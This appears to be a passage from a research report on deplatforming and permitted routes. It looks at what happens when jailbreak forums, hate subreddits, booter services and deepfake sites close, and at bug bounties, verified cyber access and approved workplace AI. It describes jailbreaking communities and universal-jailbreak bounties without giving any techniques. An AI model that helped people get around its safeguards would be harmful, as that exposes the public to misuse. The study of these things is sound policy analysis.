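In 2023, only about 1.4 percent of the forum's members had posted a jailbreak. If the same was true in 2025, roughly 3,000 people supplied jailbreaks to more than 220,000 others. The suppliers seem the most likely to carry on, because they have the skill to continue elsewhere and probably know each other. Someone who found the forum while looking for a way to make ChatGPT swear is less likely to look for an invitation to a private group.

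Shutting down a public forum also means AI companies can no longer read it to find and fix the flaws people post there. Once users move to private groups, fewer people may see each jailbreak, but it may work for longer.

### How many people follow a community

To judge how much a closure moves an activity elsewhere, a researcher needs to know how many people move, how active and extreme they become, how many newcomers the community loses, and how long the changes last. The best measurements come from communities unrelated to AI.

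In June 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where people ridiculed photographs of overweight strangers. It banned a racist forum that August. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) paired each regular contributor with a similar user of related forums that Reddit had left open. After the ban, 21 percent of the r/fatpeoplehate contributors stopped posting anywhere on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of the users paired with them. The difference was smaller for the racist forum (19 percent compared with 16), but its contributors also deleted their accounts more often.

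Contributors to the two forums who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as before, relative to similar users, but their use of hateful words fell by at least 80 percent. The other Reddit communities they joined didn't become more hateful. Some people started replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit banned these or they died out within weeks. The researchers drew their list of hateful words from the two forums, so they would have missed any new slang. Even so, a fall of that size suggests that many people had used hateful words partly because the forums welcomed such language.

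Chandrasekharan and colleagues couldn't see what people did after leaving Reddit. Some went to Voat, a similar site with looser rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted 180 posts and comments in Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate in the 90 days before the ban and 46,750 in the 90 days after. Even after that increase, the Voat version averaged only about 520 a day, about 7 percent of the roughly 7,600 a day the Reddit original had been getting.

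How often users talked about moving was a poor guide to how many had moved. As activity in the Voat forum rose sharply, the new arrivals mostly went back to insulting fat people, and the share of posts that discussed migration fell from 3.8 to 0.6 percent.

Some communities survive a move better than others. In September 2018, Reddit banned r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) attributes the growth of its counterpart on Voat mainly to a few "zealots", whereas the most active members of r/fatpeoplehate became less active after moving. People who believe they know an important hidden truth have a stronger reason to keep a community going. Jailbreakers who think AI companies are hiding information from the public may likewise stay more active after a move than those who only want to amuse themselves,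 though nobody has tested this.

People who move can also make their new site worse. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) reports that average toxicity in Voat's general-interest communities roughly doubled, from 0.12 to 0.25, before leveling off after the QAnon ban. The problem may have spread to these communities even though it didn't spread to Reddit's other communities.

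### Why the remaining members look more active

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities whose leaders had set up their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other was r/Incels, for men who believed their looks doomed them to rejection by women. Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in 2020.

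Daily posts fell by 55 percent after the Trump supporters moved and by 73 percent after the incels did. But posts per active user rose by 31 percent among the Trump supporters and by 123 percent among the incels. These increases might seem to show that moving made ordinary members more fanatical.

This can happen even if nobody posts more than before. Suppose a forum has 100 enthusiasts and 900 casual members. After it closes, most of the enthusiasts move to a new site, but only a tenth of the casual members do.

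| | Members | Monthly posts per member | Total monthly posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts before | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Casual members before | 900 | 2 | 1,800 |
| **Everyone before** | **1,000** | **5.8** | **5,800** |
| Enthusiasts after | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Casual members after | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| **Everyone after** | **150** | **13.2** | **1,980** |

Total activity falls by 66 percent, while average activity per member more than doubles. The average rises only because most of the people who posted very little have left. The enthusiasts post a quarter less than before.

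Something similar seems to have happened in both real communities. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 people who used the same name on r/The_Donald and its new website. On Reddit they had averaged 127 posts over four months, compared with 37 for all users. After the move, they typically posted about 43 percent less. The researchers found the same pattern among 286 incels. The comparison leaves out people who changed their names, who may have behaved differently.

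The Trump supporters did become more hostile. Among posts that mentioned the community's favorite targets, such as Democrats, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42 percent. If the share had risen that much across all posts, the new site would still have had only about 64 percent as many toxic posts as the old one, because it had 45 percent as many posts overall (0.45 × 1.42 ≈ 0.64). The incels' posts showed no reliable change in toxicity.

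A drop in the total number of posts is reassuring when each post does harm, as with insults. It is less reassuring for jailbreaks, because any number of people can use one that works. The 60 remaining enthusiasts in the example could probably still find plenty of jailbreaks. A smaller, angrier group may also be more dangerous if one of its members is considering violence, and a post count would not show that danger.

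Both communities also attracted fewer new people. The Trump forum drew about 78 fewer newcomers a day, a drop of 30 percent from its earlier average. The incel forum drew about 215 fewer a day than its rapid growth on Reddit would have predicted. In the long run, this may be the most valuable effect of a closure, because a curious teenager who never finds the forum may not learn the methods and excuses that existing members already know.

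### Closures that wore off in six weeks

Police have repeatedly shut down websites that sell cyberattacks. For a few dollars a month, a customer can flood someone's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Some customers are teenagers who want to disrupt a school exam or knock an opponent out of an online game. The operators claim the service is for testing your own server, and many customers have wrongly believed the attacks are legal.

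In December 2022, police seized the web addresses of 48 of these services. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 25 of them came back, half of those within 19 hours. The new addresses got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent but recovered within about six weeks. Part of that fall may have been seasonal, because attacks often decline around Christmas. In May 2023, police seized 11 services, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

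The services that returned never recovered their old traffic, so their customers must have found other ways to attack people. Vu and colleagues think some of these customers switched to new services. Measuring only visits to the seized sites would have made the operation look like a lasting success.

Advertising may have achieved more for much less money. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results. *Booting the booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, counts advertising among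 the measures that worked, along with arrests, takedowns and the closure of a hacking forum's section for these services.

The advertisements reached people before they had chosen a service, when learning that the attacks were illegal could still change their minds. They also removed an excuse, as OpenAI's warnings may do. The takedowns seem to have had some of the same effect. People on the hacking forum that Vu and colleagues followed had commonly described the attacks as legal or assumed that the police would ignore them five years earlier, but this was no longer common. Some operators also gave up, including two who advertised their software for sale or looked for freelance work.

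Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the same research, argues that it would be a win if only committed criminals kept using these services. That is reasonable if bored teenagers do much of the damage. The same aim would be reasonable for nudify apps, since a boy who wants to embarrass a classmate may not bother if he has to search for a tool. But it would be a poor aim for weapons development, where the few people who persist are the main danger.

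A community can also return to its original site. In August 2022, internet providers blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, and its users quickly moved to Telegram. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that most of the activity returned to the forum once it was available again. Measuring the forum's activity only during the disruption would have greatly overestimated the block's lasting effect.

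### When the model is on the user's own computer

A community that loses its forum may still depend on an AI company. For example, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that some people who make sexual images with Grok now meet in Telegram groups. If Telegram closes a group, the members can start another, but xAI, which runs Grok, can still refuse their requests and close their accounts.

Companies can't refuse, warn or ban people who download a model and run it themselves, because they don't see those people's requests. Developers also can't recall copies of a model once they have released it. Han and colleagues found that MrDeepFakes members relied heavily on freely available software and had got around protections that some developers built into it. One member wrote that "Deepfakes will not die" because the technology was open source and people were still improving it. After the site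 closed, members could still use the software they had on their computers.

When the site closed, its members lost a source of help. More than half of its discussion threads were in the section on tools for making deepfake videos. Han and colleagues found that creators' three main obstacles were finding enough pictures of the victim's face, learning the software and getting a powerful computer. A beginner who couldn't manage this could pay someone else, at an average advertised price of $87.50 per video. Closing the site therefore probably hindered beginners more than experts.

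Beginners need this help less than they used to, because nudify apps and services like Grok have made the images easy to make. They can also ask strangers to make them, as people do on 4chan. A few people with the right software can fulfill requests from many more who don't have it, so to be effective, a closure would have to stop nearly all the makers or discourage people from asking.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many people use downloaded models this way. In late 2023, only 1 percent of threads on MrDeepFakes were in its section on Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, but most of the site's members were making videos with other software. People posted almost 44,000 items labeled "AI-generated" on Website B in the 11 months that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, but the label doesn't show whether an image came from a downloaded model or an online service,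 or whether it depicts a real person.

Companies that distribute models can still make them harder to find. Civitai, a website where people share image models, tightened its policies in April 2025, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act approached. A change like that can stop new downloads of a model from the site, but it doesn't affect people who already have the model.

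## Does offering a permitted route reduce violations?

Some people break AI rules to do things that would be harmless, or even useful, with permission. For example, a security researcher gets around a filter to test her own company's server, or an employee pastes a report into a banned chatbot because he has no approved one. If the provider or employer gave them an allowed way to do the same thing, they would lose their reason for breaking the rule and could no longer claim they had to break it. Paid music services may have reduced piracy this way.

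| What the person wants | Permitted route | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| To satisfy curiosity or win recognition | Bug bounties and red-teaming contests | Often invited experts, though some contests are open to anyone |
| To do security work | Verified access to a less restricted model | People and organizations the AI company has vetted |
| To write erotica | A setting for adults | Nobody yet on ChatGPT |
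| To get a job done faster | AI tools approved by the employer | Staff whose employer supplies them |

The companies running these programs don't seem to have published violation figures from before and after the programs began. The closest evidence on outcomes comes from programs for young hackers, and it is weak.

### Why counting violations can mislead

Permitting an activity reduces violations automatically, because the same behavior no longer breaks a rule. Suppose 50 employees at a company use a banned chatbot, and 20 of them paste in clients' data. If the company then approves the chatbot for everything except client data, the number of violators falls from 50 to 20 without anybody changing what they do.

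Now suppose the approval also encourages 30 more employees to start using the chatbot, and 5 of them paste in clients' data. There are now 25 violators, half as many as before the approval, but the harmful violation is 25 percent more common. A permitted route can thus normalize an activity even while the official figures improve. A fair test would count only the behavior that is still banned, both before and after the approval.

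Permitting some uses of AI doesn't end violations either. More than a third of the surveyed ICML reviewers who were allowed to use AI in some ways admitted to a prohibited use.

### Verified access for security work

Permission matters a great deal in computer security because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Anyone can use Claude to look for flaws in their own code, but filters may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to check whether a flaw can be exploited. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), expanded in October, gives approved applicants models that block fewer security requests.

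The program has three tiers. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply only for Defense Access and need a paid plan. Organizations can also apply for Red Team Access or Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applicants together with the US government. Applicants prove who they are, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

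Approved users still have to follow the whole usage policy. Anthropic normally keeps their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw their access. Cycode, a security company that joined the program, says some activities, such as writing ransomware, stay blocked for everyone. The permission is also narrower than some professionals need, because a firm that wants to use its access to test a client's systems has to get separate approval.

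Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reported in April that OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program was growing from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Participants in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI writes in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, an organization's answers on the application form become part of its contract, so it can hardly claim later that it didn't know what it had agreed to.

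These programs may mostly serve people who would have followed the rules anyway. People willing to prove their identity, describe their work and let the company keep their data probably weren't reselling stolen accounts. A company could approve thousands of them and barely change the number of violations. The program could still be worthwhile, because honest professionals would get more done. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* states that an earlier version of the program aimed to let professionals carry on legitimate work with minimal interruption.

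Impostors are a bigger worry, because anyone who gets through the checks receives a more dangerous tool than an ordinary account provides. Some criminals already keep a stock of accounts that have passed identity checks elsewhere. Others steal access from real customers, like the hacker who attacked European parties using only stolen API keys. To make this harder, Anthropic is requiring members with Defense Access to replace API keys with a phishing-resistant login method by December 15, 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

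Stricter checks also turn away more honest applicants. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organization works in and is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A researcher rejected for reasons she can't change may feel more justified in getting around the filter than she did before she applied.

Biologists could use verified access too, but a mistaken approval might be far more harmful, and credentials alone would not be enough to decide whom to approve. In May, Anthropic banned a covert platform that some life scientists had used. A credential check might have confirmed that they were scientists without showing whether their chikungunya project was safe.

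Providers could measure whether verified access reduces violations. A company with a backlog of applications could approve qualified people in random order, as the Czech town did with its speeding tickets. It could then compare how often approved and waiting applicants tried to get around the filters.

### Bounties and contests for the curious

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* asked for universal jailbreaks that could help someone misuse Claude for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across many requests. The company brought back researchers from an earlier bounty and let other people with relevant experience apply for an invitation.

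This would suit the jailbreaker who hoped somebody would hire him. But applicants had to be experienced testers or show they could already find jailbreaks, and a beginner may get that experience by jailbreaking without permission. Open contests avoid this problem, and a public ranking gives people the recognition they might otherwise seek on a forum.

Both routes cover only the tests that the organizers choose. Someone who wonders whether a chatbot will do a particular thing is unlikely to wait for a contest. People may also learn techniques in a contest that they later use elsewhere.

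### Legal protection for researchers

OpenAI forbids unsolicited safety testing, so outsiders who find a serious flaw may lose their accounts by reporting how they found it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. Companies would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting an independent body decide who qualifies for protection.

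This protection might have spared the security researcher who lost his OpenAI account for 11 days over reverse engineering that the rules allowed. But a company can make promises only about its own conduct, so it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. That matters most for tests involving child abuse material, where the testing itself may be illegal.

Almost anyone can claim to be acting in good faith. The man who posted sexual deepfakes of real people said he was exposing an unsafe model. A company could avoid having to judge sincerity by requiring researchers to report flaws privately and get consent before using real people's images. The man would fail both conditions.

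### ChatGPT's missing adult mode

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before launching it. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026).

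OpenAI's usage policy has no general ban on erotica, but ChatGPT may refuse to write it, and an adult who tries to get around the refusal breaks the rule against circumventing safeguards. That user can also point out that OpenAI once thought adults should have this option. Announcing a permitted route and then withdrawing it may give people a better excuse for breaking the rules than never mentioning it.

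An adult mode would remove some violations but create others, because some teenagers would lie about their age to use it. Looser rules on sexual content also don't ensure that users respect the remaining limits. Grok, which TechSpot contrasts with ChatGPT, is known for its "Spicy" mode, and people still used it to make sexual images of real women.

### Approved tools at work

SiliconANGLE's *Shadow AI* (2025) describes Katie Smith, who worked in data analytics at a retail chain that blocked every generative AI website. She still used a personal ChatGPT account to help write her work emails. She then moved to a consulting firm that gives its staff copilots and other AI tools. The retailer's ban led her to use an unapproved tool, but one person's experience can't show how many employees would stop using unapproved tools if they had an approved one.

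Some employers try to approve tools quickly instead of blocking them. The software company SAS keeps a list of permitted tools, promises fast decisions on requests to add more, and blocks only a handful of services. It tested Microsoft's Copilot on 300 volunteers, who reported saving about 40 minutes a week, and then expanded the trial to 600 people. These results show that staff found Copilot useful, but not whether they used fewer unapproved tools.

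Supplying one chatbot may not be enough. SiliconANGLE cites a Prompt Security survey which found that organizations used an average of 67 AI tools, 90 percent of them unapproved. Prompt Security sells protection against this problem, so it benefits from large figures. But if the figures are even roughly right, an employee who has an approved chatbot may still use an unapproved tool for slides or meeting notes. Liu and colleagues' mixed results on inadequate workplace tools are another reason to doubt that one chatbot is enough.

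Approved tools should reduce violations most when employees have a real need, as did the blind software professionals who secretly used AI to keep up in meetings. An employer could test this by giving a tool to randomly chosen offices first, then comparing their visits to unapproved AI sites with those from offices still waiting for it. This comparison would miss anything people did on their own phones.

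### Steering young hackers into legal work

The Dutch program Hack_Right is for young first offenders who have committed crimes such as hacking. It places them with organizations that teach them to hack legally. They complete technical assignments and reflect on their offense, according to *An alternative intervention for juvenile hackers?*. The program can replace ordinary punishment or be added to it.

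The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Hack_Right* describes an evaluation of the program's first 14 pilots, based on 28 interviews. The content varied between participants, who were more critical than the people running the program. The evaluation examined the program's design and delivery, so it can't show whether anyone committed fewer crimes. The Dutch police also have a one-day program for people aged 12 to 25 who are interested in computers. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Keeping Young ICT Talent on the Right Path* describes a similar evaluation of three of the one-day program's pilots.

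The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) followed 1,041 people whom British police had referred to its diversion program, 842 of them under 18. By September 2025, six (0.58 percent) had a new proven offense under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.8 percent) had a new proven offense of any kind.

The agency compares the 0.58 percent with an estimate that 1.14 percent of British teenagers persistently commit cyber offenses, and suggests that the program's real success is probably greater. This is doubtful because the teenagers reported their own offenses in a survey, whereas the program's figure counts only offenses that the authorities proved. If the authorities proved the offenses of only one in ten reoffenders, the true rate would be 5.8 percent. The margin of error on the program's figure also runs from 0.3 to 1.3 percent, which includes the 1.14 percent estimate.

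The overall reoffending rate looks better, at less than half the national average of about 29 percent, even though many participants were followed for longer than the one year that the national figures cover. But the national figures describe people with a proven offense, while police also refer people to the program who have only shown signs of getting involved in cybercrime. They might not have offended even without the program. The National Crime Agency acknowledges that it had no matched comparison group and doesn't claim that the program caused the difference.

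In a smaller study, *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) examined what a legal route adds to a warning. They compared people who attended British workshops on the law, technical training and careers with people who got only a police visit or letter. Participants reported less offending afterward, but workshop attendees didn't report significantly less than the others. The attendees valued hearing about careers and lawful ways to develop their skills.

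Only 23 of the 182 people invited took part, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Ten of the 12 who attended a workshop had also been visited by police, and officers chose whom to invite partly by how serious they thought the offending was. A useful program could therefore have looked ineffective. Bada and colleagues recommended a randomized trial.

### What no permitted route can offer

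People motivated by money are harder to redirect than people motivated by curiosity. In the British program, six of the 15 people who had previously committed fraud by false representation reoffended (40 percent), compared with 13.4 percent of everyone else. The group is small, but the result matches the staff's impression that financially motivated offenders need a different approach. The National Crime Agency suggests supervised ways for them to earn money legally. Someone selling jailbroken access to a chatbot collects payments from customers every month, so a bounty that pays once for each new flaw may not be enough.

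Some students don't want to write their essays at all. A university can let them use AI to find sources or check grammar, but they still have to write the essay.

People who want to hurt someone have no use for a harmless substitute. Jesse sent deepfakes to his former girlfriend's colleagues because he wanted to humiliate her, and pictures of an invented woman wouldn't have done that. People without a grudge may also reject the substitute. Some users who had a tool for making sexual images of invented people asked its developer for a way to undress real ones. OpenAI offers people looking for child sexual abuse material help with stopping, since no version of what they want is acceptable.

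A permitted route also offers little to someone who objects to asking for permission. A jailbreaker who thinks AI companies have no right to decide what he may read would be accepting that right if he applied for access. And if he jailbreaks chatbots mainly because it is forbidden, he would enjoy it less with permission.
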